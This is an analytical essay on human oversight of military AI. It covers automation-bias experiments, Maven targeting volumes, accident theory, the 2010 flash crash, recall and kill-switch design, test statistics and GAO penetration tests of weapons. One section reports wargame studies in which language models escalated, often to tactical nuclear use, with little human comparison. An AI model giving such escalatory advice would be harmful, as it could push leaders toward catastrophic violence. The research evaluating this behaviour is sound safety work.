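The largest study with a military task is by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022 across nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised five times with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

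After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the recommendation was correct. People switched more often when the source was an AI and when it was described as extensively tested. Automation bias was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and lower among those with the most knowledge and experience.

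In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 and 236 completed it. For comparison, the researchers used 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture:

| Result | Cadets | Public |
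|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted figures account for differences such as age, sex, practice score and knowledge of AI. The gap between the two groups is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The figures understate how often the advice misled people, because only someone whose first answer was right could switch to a wrong one. If first answers were about as accurate as in practice, wrong advice changed roughly 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's to wrong ones.

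Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That is probably too strong, because they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed was not rejecting its advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds had AI advice, which comes to about 519 rounds. The researchers counted 516, nearly all of them. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

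The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was labeled well tested, 8.5% of the time compared with 4.6%. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting such a source more is sensible if the label is true, but in this experiment the "well-tested" source was wrong as often as the other one. Officers with the same habit would defer more to a product whose maker had exaggerated its testing.

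It's hard to say how much of the cadets' advantage came from their training. They volunteered, were better at the task to begin with, and took the test three years after the public did, by which time AI had become much more familiar. The adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but it can't separate the effect of military education from the effect of the kind of person who gets into West Point.

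Catch rates in a real targeting cell could well be lower. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, while a targeting officer usually sees the machine's proposal first. Participants also had good reason to doubt the advice, because it was wrong about half the time. Staff who have seen 97 good proposals in a row have much less reason to doubt the next three. However, an officer may have more than ten seconds to decide, and colleagues to ask.

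### Approval at volume

The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, combines intelligence feeds and helps American staff find and process targets. It was central to Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks.

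In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) says the systems compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that they cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours. Both figures could be true if the seconds refer to one step, such as matching data to a location, and the hours to the whole process. Neither shows how long a person looked at each target. Stanley's office is responsible for Maven, and his statement gives no rate of wrong proposals, refusals or wrongful strikes.

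The number of targets alone doesn't prove that people approved them carelessly. If the campaign lasted six weeks, 13,000 targets would be about 310 a day. Checking each one for ten minutes would take about 52 hours of work a day, or seven people on eight-hour shifts. Stanley says the platform has more than 50,000 users, so the military could easily have assigned more people.

A surge in proposals would be much harder to handle. Kahn and colleagues cite research on an earlier use of Maven, in which 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000. If 20 reviewers split 1,000 proposals over an eight-hour shift, they would have just under ten minutes for each. If the proposals all arrived within an hour and had to be reviewed in that time, they would have 72 seconds for each, which an average over the whole campaign would not show.

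The share of errors that reviewers catch makes a large difference at this scale. If 3% of 13,000 proposals were wrong, reviewers who caught 80% of the errors would let through 78 wrongful strikes, and reviewers who caught 10% would let through 351. The 3% is invented, and software may not have proposed every target in Iran. Without the real rates, the 13,000 strikes are evidence of output but not much evidence of the quality of review.

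Sources disagree about how long analysts spent reviewing the output of Lavender, a system Israel used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Jovchevski and colleagues cite evidence that analysts often approved its proposals with minimal scrutiny, sometimes within seconds. Kahn and colleagues say that early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, responsibility would shift to the commanders, but the targets would be no more accurate, because a low confidence threshold lets more wrong names through however long an analyst looks.

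Slow review can also fail. In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Cummings blames faulty maps and a review process that failed to catch the error. Planners had time to check a fixed target, but the review did not give them a correct address to compare with the wrong one.

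In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed the man's car for about eight hours, believing that he was preparing an attack. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, among other things. Watching for longer gave the analysts more innocent actions to misinterpret. Assigning someone to argue that the man was harmless might have helped more than another hour of watching.

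### Approval, certification and training

Critics of nominal human approval argue that it gives people false confidence. Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, cited the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982, as an example in Military Times. The machine often stopped with an unclear error message, and the operator had to press P to continue. Operators got used to doing this dozens or even hundreds of times a day, so pressing P no longer meant they had checked anything. The machine's software had serious flaws, and six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal.

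Dickerson concludes that the illusion of oversight is worse than having none. The formula alone doesn't support him, since even a 10% catch rate removes some errors. But he may be right once the illusion's effect on other people's decisions is included. Suppose a commander will accept an error rate of 0.6% after staff checks. He believes staff catch 80% of errors, so he approves a machine that errs 3% of the time. If they catch only 10%, the error rate after checks is 2.7%. If he had known the check was so weak, he could have refused the machine or demanded a much better one.

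Cummings would put more effort into certifying weapons and less into keeping people in control of them. She cites a 1994 accident over northern Iraq in which two American F-15s shot down two American helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. One controller had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighters, on the same radar aircraft, did not know. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident. Cummings argues that pilots under such pressure fall far short of meaningful control.

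Under her proposal, senior people would still decide which targets to attack and under what conditions. Testers would then have to show that an autonomous weapon identifies and attacks those targets better than people would in similar circumstances. She says the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 she judged that machine vision was far too unreliable for moving targets and that people still had to identify them. She also wants to end American weapons makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

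Cummings's argument is strongest for targets like bridges, where a pilot in the last seconds is more likely to add an error than to catch one. But it depends on a test that may not exist, since she herself says that engineers can't predict when a vision system will misidentify something. A certified weapon would also have hit the Chinese embassy, because the mistake was in the coordinates that people gave it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) makes a more modest case for certifying systems before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that officials know where each system is most likely to fail. Such a certificate could help supervisors decide when to pay closest attention.

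Ramos, whose own decision in Afghanistan was wrong, still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter. He argues that on a city street a soldier has to judge whether a crouching child is hurt, hiding or planting a bomb, and that software can only compare patterns. His own case better supports using software to inform the decision, because he says a system that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome.

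Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. But she thinks armed forces are unusually well placed to make supervision work, because they control how their people train, what rules they follow and when they should keep out. For example, F/A-18 pilots monitor a catapult launch but take their hands off the control stick, because the computer sets the angle more safely than they can. This is a good example of removing human control from one step, though a catapult launch is short, happens the same way many times and has no opponent trying to confuse the computer.

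Hawley is less hopeful about training. He wants crews to train on hard cases and learn from experience when they can trust the system. But he says he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and he thinks it is unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise such a weapon reliably. He still supports heavy automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who check too much could be overwhelmed and let missiles through.

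Better design may help where there is time to use it. Jovchevski and colleagues report that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's analysis. They propose tools that make users stop and think, such as software that questions their reasoning or presents reasons why the recommendation may be wrong. A simpler version would ask officers to identify the target themselves before showing them the machine's answer, as the aircraft experiment did. At 310 targets a day, an extra 30 seconds for each would take less than three hours of staff time in total, but a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile may not have 30 seconds to spare.

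A force could test whether its supervisors are useful by running an exercise at wartime speed and planting known errors among the system's proposals, without telling them which proposals are wrong. It would also have to count the correct proposals they rejected. If a team caught only 2 of 20 planted errors, its commander could give it more people, more time or another source of information, and should not treat its approval as a safeguard until the result improved.

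## Errors at machine speed and the means of stopping them

Supervisors who fail to notice that a system has chosen a wrong target may still be able to stop later attacks. The number of attacks before they do depends on how fast the machines work and how long people need to halt them. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper for CNAS, uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system can do before people correct it. This harm increases with the weapon's power, speed, ammunition and range, and with the delay between the failure and the correction. Scharre also adds up the damage across every unit of the same type, since identical units will probably share the flaw.

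A simple version of his account is:

wrongful attacks = units × wrongful attacks per unit per hour × hours to stop

If 50 units each make six wrongful attacks an hour and people halt them after 30 minutes, they make 150 wrongful attacks in total. A single unit with the same fault makes three. This calculation assumes that every unit has the fault, keeps finding targets and doesn't run out of ammunition.

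Suppose that, of the 30 minutes, the staff take 20 to notice that something is wrong, eight to work out what it is and agree to stop, and two to get the order to the units. An instant radio link would only cut the total from 150 to 140, while noticing the fault in five minutes would cut it to 75. A force may therefore gain more from a second drone that films the strikes than from a faster way to send the stop order.

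Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar signals. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself when it strikes, can circle for more than two and a half hours looking for radars over a wide area. If both were prone to mistaking civilian radars for military ones, the Harpy would have far more time and space to find one. It could still hit only one wrong target, but a reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it had fired them all.

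He concludes that a person who approves each attack is valuable even if they miss the first error, because they can refuse the next attack. This is right as long as they find out about the error.

A system with high damage potential isn't necessarily the riskier choice. If the fault appears on 1% of missions and causes 150 wrongful attacks each time, the fleet of 50 averages 1.5 wrongful attacks per mission. Fifty human crews who each make one wrongful attack in every 25 missions average two. The machines do better on average, but 150 wrongful attacks in half an hour could start a war that two would not.

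### Accidents nobody foresaw

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the design of the system, although they may be rare.

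His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed and a repair tag hid the warning light. A second valve opened to release pressure, then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the one stuck open.

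Rare combinations like this become likely when a system runs often enough. If the chance of an accident is one in a million at each encounter, the chance of at least one accident in three million encounters is 95%. Air defence systems can realistically have that many encounters. Scharre cites the Defense Science Board's estimate that Patriot batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

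Testing can miss a combination of conditions that looks obvious afterwards. On the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, the onboard computers failed on eight jets as they crossed the international date line. The designers knew about the date line, but their tests had not shown what the software would do there.

Other researchers replied that some organisations run hazardous, complex systems for years with few accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, nuclear power and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier, young crews with high turnover land jets close to fuel and bombs. The researchers credited the carriers' good record to constant practice, overlapping checks, open reporting of small mistakes and a rule that even a junior sailor could halt flight operations. Scharre says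 NASA's engineers had similar success with software, eliminating the errors in the space shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines of code, but he thinks their method would be unworkable for the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines.

This argument is hard to settle with evidence, because Perrow gives no rate of accidents and a decade without them could be due to skill or luck. Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow. Good habits can also fade, as they did in the *Gettysburg*'s carrier group.

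Even if the Berkeley researchers are right, their findings don't transfer easily to autonomous weapons. Carrier crews learn from thousands of landings a year, while a drone fleet may face a particular enemy's jammers and decoys for the first time in battle. Carrier safety also depends on people with the time and authority to stop an operation, and a force that removes its operators loses many of those people.

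### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Automated share trading shows what can happen when competitors' programs react to one another. On 6 May 2010, traders in American markets were already nervous about Greece when an investment firm used a program to sell about $4 billion of E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program set its selling speed by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them back and forth to one another. That raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster.

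FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* and a post by Drum (2010) give most of the timeline:

- **2:32 p.m.** The firm's program starts selling.
- **2:32 to 2:45.** It sells about 35,000 contracts. Investors who want to reduce their holdings sell a net 80,000 in all, while those who want to increase them buy only about 50,000.
- **2:45:28.** A safeguard at the exchange automatically stops E-Mini trading for five seconds.
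- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes, prices stabilise and the market starts to recover.
- **2:51.** The firm's program finally stops, having gone on selling while prices rose.

During the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. An automatic rule paused trading in E-Mini S&P 500 futures for five seconds. According to the regulators, selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers appeared. One crash can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing makes it likely. No supervisor could have diagnosed the problem and acted within those five seconds, but people had helped in advance by writing the rule that triggered the pause.

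The regulators' account of the cause is disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance in orders. If so, an opponent helped cause the crash by exploiting how other people's programs behaved. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined, as Perrow's theory would predict.

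The new safeguards pause trading for longer. In June 2010 regulators approved a five-minute halt in any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). An advisory committee said the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*). The halts limit sudden falls but don't prevent them. Scharre reports that they were triggered more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

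### Why war has no agreed pause

Every E-Mini order passed through one exchange, so the exchange could stop all the buyers and sellers at once. In a war, nobody can stop both sides' weapons this way. A commander who stops first can't check whether the enemy has stopped too, and the enemy gains by continuing to attack. A missile strike also can't be reversed, whereas exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices that afternoon.

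Talking to the enemy doesn't fully solve this. Scharre points out that Soviet officers could have used the hotline to Washington during the false alarm of 1983. The Americans would have denied launching missiles whether or not they had launched any, so their denial would have been weak evidence.

Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* warns of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons malfunction or react to one another and a crisis escalates before people can intervene. The idea is an analogy with the crash, and there is no known case of a flash war. Physical weapons also take longer to act than trading programs because they have to travel. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound needs about 100 seconds to cover 100 km. That is enough time for an automatic safeguard to act, and perhaps for an alert crew, but probably not for two governments to confer. Cyber weapons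 don't have this travel time, so they are more like trading programs.

### Language models in simulated crises

Even without controlling weapons, language models could speed up a crisis by giving leaders escalatory advice faster than their staff can examine it. Researchers have put such models in charge of simulated countries to find out what the models recommend.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The study scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still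 more common, and that violent or nuclear ones were rare outliers in most of the models. These models are now several generations old, and the study matters mostly because others have reused its design. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, applies it to more realistic conflicts and adds measures of legal and moral risk.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, found that two simple changes greatly reduced escalation. They repeated the version of the game that starts without a crisis, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which had an average escalation score of 6.37. Removing almost all randomness from its output cut the score to 3.33, and telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score to 2.76. The de-escalation prompt also eliminated nuclear actions, which had averaged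 0.08 per country in each game.

They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their evidence is limited because they ran each version only ten times. A version that took no nuclear action in ten games could still take one in up to about a quarter of games. Their score also measures only escalation, so a model that surrendered to every threat would do very well on it. They acknowledge that the score doesn't show whether the countries achieved their aims.

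#### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored at 1,000. The first use of a tactical nuclear weapon scored 450.

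At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's 21 games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, so Payne can't attribute the whole difference to time pressure.

The game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more escalatory one, to imitate a technical fault or an unauthorised act, and only the player affected knew that it was an accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks happened this way. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider but still limited nuclear campaign in the other, but both choices were so close to all-out war that a single fault was enough to cause it.

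Payne's games push players towards escalation through stylised victory conditions and, in some scenarios, a warning that the opportunity may not come again. No people played them, so the 95% figure can't show that the models were more aggressive than human players would have been.

#### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers with single questions rather than a game. The questions came from 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the countries and wording, and running each prompt five times, produced about 380,000 answers. The escalation questions offered five choices: take no forceful action, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten to use nuclear weapons, or use them.

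The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% of answers (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (GLM, another Chinese model). Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Averaged across the models, the nuclear share was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, since real countries have different nuclear doctrines.

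All five attempts gave the same answer for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be so different. Part of this variation comes from the researchers' fairly high randomness setting. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that a lower setting would make the answers more consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

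#### From a simulation to a fielded system

Both 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, but chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. A game gives the model many turns in which it could use nuclear weapons, and a rival that retaliates. Neither figure is therefore the model's general rate of nuclear use, and the rate would probably be different again in an army's planning tool.

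Few studies compare models with people. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers first had them simulate a discussion among the players. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares eight models with governments in real territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015, though those governments weren't playing the same game as the models. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers but recommend that future studies collect them.

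Simulations are good at revealing weaknesses, such as advice that changes when someone mentions a deadline or asks the question again. They can't show how often a fielded system would cause a disaster, because that also depends on its instructions, the documents it can read, its tools and the people who check its work. A force should run similar tests on the complete system it intends to use and count how often its staff reject bad recommendations.

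### Recalling a weapon in flight

In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at a reported radar site in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the video became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. A later review of the video found a church and no identifiable radar. Scharre uses the case to show the value of a person who can still intervene.

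The officer needed a working radio link. Any link that can turn a weapon away from a church is an override channel, which an opponent may be able to jam or imitate. Leaving it out prevents that interference but also leaves no way to stop the weapon's mistakes.

Headquarters can guard against forged recall orders by signing the real ones, as software suppliers sign their updates. Each weapon needs only the means to check signatures, so an enemy who captures one can't use it to forge orders. Each order should also carry a new number, or the enemy could record a genuine recall and replay it during the next attack.

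None of this helps against jamming or a stolen key. Defense One notes that an intruder who takes over a highly autonomous weapon needs only to change its general instructions, because the weapon will work out the rest. Designers can reduce the damage a thief could do by letting the channel carry only orders to stop, so that the thief could disarm the fleet but not send it against its owners.

Defense One also points out that a software "kill switch" works only while the software responds. A separate circuit that cuts power to the weapon's firing mechanism would avoid that problem if it didn't rely on the same computer.

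### Limits that work without a link

Designers can also build in limits that work without a message from headquarters. The Hague Convention of 1907 banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. Directive 3000.09 similarly calls for American autonomous weapons to finish an attack within the time and area their commander intended, and to break it off or request further instructions if they cannot.

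The table applies different limits to the 50 faulty units, again with invented numbers. Each unit carries ten munitions and can fly for two hours. Staff need 30 minutes to stop the units if the recall order gets through.

| Safeguard | Wrongful attacks if recall works | Wrongful attacks if the enemy jams it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall order only | 150 | 500 |
| Recall and a 20-minute time limit | 100 | 100 |
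| Recall and only two munitions per unit | 100 | 100 |
| Recall and a search area with a tenth as many non-targets | 15 | 60 |
| Recall and stopping unless headquarters renews permission every five minutes | 150 | up to 25 |

Stopping by default does best under jamming because the units halt within five minutes of losing contact. It adds nothing when the link works, since staff who haven't noticed the fault will keep renewing permission. It also lets an opponent with a jammer stop every correct attack.

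A time limit is harder to interfere with, provided the weapon uses its own clock rather than a satellite signal. But a drone with 20 minutes to search may return to base just before the enemy's launcher comes out of hiding.

The search area reduces wrongful attacks the most in this example, but only because someone chose an area with few civilians. The weapon also relies on navigation to stay inside the area, so an opponent who spoofs that navigation may be able to shift the boundary. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, automatically marks off a moving "do not engage" sector around each friendly aircraft, and a person still approves each shot.

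Limiting ammunition is the crudest safeguard and probably the most dependable, because a drone carrying two missiles cannot fire a third, whatever false signal it receives. But it can also hit at most two real targets, so a commander would need more drones to do the same work. If those drones all have the same flaw, together they could do much of the damage that the limit was meant to prevent.

These limits work better together. With the smaller area and the 20-minute limit, the total falls to 10 wrongful attacks even if the enemy jams the recall order. A force can accept a jammable channel much more easily when its failure would lead to 10 such attacks rather than 500.

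### When stopping leaves a force undefended

Stopping is safe when doing nothing leaves everyone roughly where they were. A drone looking for vehicles near a town can usually break off, and its owners can send it back tomorrow. It still needs somewhere to go, which its lost-link behaviour determines, and a weapon already diving needs an empty field to come down in.

Suppose a ship's defences destroy 90% of incoming missiles, and 40 arrive over ten minutes. If the system shuts down for two of those minutes, about seven missiles get through that it would have destroyed. If a fault was causing six wrongful attacks an hour, the shutdown would prevent only 0.2 of them on average. In a quiet hour, the same shutdown would let no missiles through. No single default for shutting down is right in both situations, so the captain should be able to change it as the threat changes.

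It is also hard to choose what should trigger an automatic stop. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices move too far too fast. An unusually high rate of fire would be a less reliable trigger for a weapon, because a mass raid can cause it as well as a malfunction. A better safeguard would compare the battery's tracks with those of a neighbouring radar and stop the battery only if that radar detects nothing there. Even then, an opponent might try to trigger the stop just before the real attack.

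A defensive system can often fall back to a narrower task instead of shutting down. For example, after a suspected fault, a ship's system could fire without approval only at fast objects heading straight for the ship, and need a person's approval to fire at anything else. Two batteries that cover the same airfield could also stop for self-checks one at a time. Checking both would take longer, but one battery would still be working if missiles came.

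## Why confidence in automated systems exceeds the evidence

Recall orders, time limits and automatic stops can be trusted only as far as they have been tested, and so can the weapons they restrain. Suppose a drone's targeting software gets through 300 trials without attacking anything it should have spared. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the software could still have a failure rate of 1%.

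If the software fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set the 95% upper limit at the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20. For more than about 30 trials, the answer is close to:

95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 1%, or 10 failures in 1,000 uses. The true rate may be far lower, but testers can't establish that from 300 trials. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, they need 3,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure would raise it to about 1.6 in 1,000. Testers run far fewer trials of expensive weapons, and after ten missile firings without a failure, the limit is still 26%.

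The trials also have to be independent. If testers fly 30 times on each of ten days, and the software fails only in certain light, they have tested only about ten conditions, and the limit is again closer to 26%.

Even many more trials can miss a flaw that an opponent could exploit. Suppose the software always fails when a vehicle has a particular pattern on its roof, and the pattern appears in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary scenes. There is a 97% chance that 300 trials never include it, and a 74% chance that 3,000 trials don't. The 1% limit is still correct for ordinary scenes, where this flaw causes failures only 0.01% of the time. But an opponent who discovers the pattern can paint it on every vehicle, raising the failure rate to 100%. To find such flaws, testers have to search for them as an attacker would.

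### What testers found when they attacked American weapons

The best public record of a search for security flaws in weapon systems is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, an October 2018 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. It reviews tests from 2012 to 2017 in which military teams tried to break into weapon systems under development. The teams found flaws that could make the mission fail in nearly every major programme that went through operational testing.

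A test team of two got into one system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens as they worked. Testers guessed one administrator's password in nine seconds. They looked up others on the internet, because programmes had installed commercial software and kept its default passwords. A test official told GAO that such times mean little, since a determined enemy could spend months or years breaking in. For the same reason, a system that holds out for the length of a test isn't necessarily secure.

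The operators were a weak backup. One test team worked unnoticed for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted a system to interrupt its mission, the operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed. In another test the intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so operators had stopped paying attention to it.

Some flaws went unfixed after they were found. One programme had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution but blamed contractor error for the failure to apply it.

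Many officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose programmes had never had a cybersecurity assessment. They cited security controls or the lack of a direct internet connection. But a control works only if its designers set it up properly. One system limited what each user could do, yet sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password. Even if a system has no direct internet connection, an attacker may get in through its radio or radar receiver.

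Some officials whose systems had been assessed questioned the results, saying the testers had received more information and access than a real enemy would. That objection is reasonable for a casual intruder, but a hostile state can spend years collecting design details. Most test teams had a few days to a few weeks, and one had only 41 hours. Testers also couldn't attack some routes, such as one contractor's corporate network. Officials who dismissed these tests as unrealistic but accepted a list of untested controls applied a stricter standard to evidence of weakness than to evidence of security.

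These results are about a decade old, and programmes had a chance to fix the flaws before fielding. In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that programmes were carrying out more cyber assessments, but that three of the five contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when awarded. The Army's 2025 memorandum on its command prototype described some of the same weaknesses in a much newer system.

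### A smaller testing office

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is supposed to establish whether newer weapons do better. The armed services run the tests, and DOT&E independently checks whether they are adequate and what they show. Congress created the office in 1983 after years of embarrassing weapon failures, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an article by the watchdog group POGO.

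On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to drop functions the law didn't require and to cut its civilian staff. He said a review had found redundant work that slowed the deployment of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*.

The authorised civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) also cites GAO but puts the starting figure at 126. The initial cut was therefore about two-thirds or three-quarters, depending on which starting figure is used.

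The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. On the lower staff count, there were about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts, nearly six just after them and just under four by January. The ratio fell by January because the office had regained 15 posts, but with 265 programmes it would still have been nearly six.

The ratio also doesn't measure expertise. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some staff now oversee programmes in areas of warfare they don't know well. According to Warren's letter, the office also lost senior civilians whose rank had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. Their rank matters because testers sometimes have to tell a general that a weapon isn't ready.

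Congress gave DOT&E 60 days to explain how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The article describes a risk that troops will receive weapons with undiscovered faults, but reports no confirmed case.

The cuts to DOT&E came at a bad time for testing autonomous weapons. In December 2024, the Pentagon issued the policy on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems that DOT&E's *2024 Executive Summary* had promised. Less than six months later, DOT&E lost most of its civilian posts.

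Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, writes in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". He wants simulations, continually checked against physical tests, to fill part of the gap. A simulator might run 3,000 trials overnight, but the 3/n limit would then apply only to the simulated enemy. Quade also wants to combine data from makers', development and operational tests. Evaluators would get more data sooner, but the makers would have chosen the conditions for some of it. DOT&E reports gaps in its ability to test long-range attacks that depend on networks.

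Some weapons enter service before the formal trials are over. FlightGlobal reports that a new American anti-radar missile succeeded in one of three test firings in fiscal year 2025. With so few firings, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%. The missile is planned to reach its initial capability early in fiscal year 2027, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, expects the main operational trials only after that.

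### Demonstrations and trials under stress

A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once, usually in conditions its maker helped to choose. A stress test is meant to show when the system stops working, so someone other than the maker should choose the weather, jamming and enemy behaviour.

American drone boats had two accidents in 2025 with no enemy involved. Reuters reported that August that one boat had stalled during a Navy test off California, and another had hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the towing boat's captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a mix of software failures and human error. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris,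 which supplied control software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

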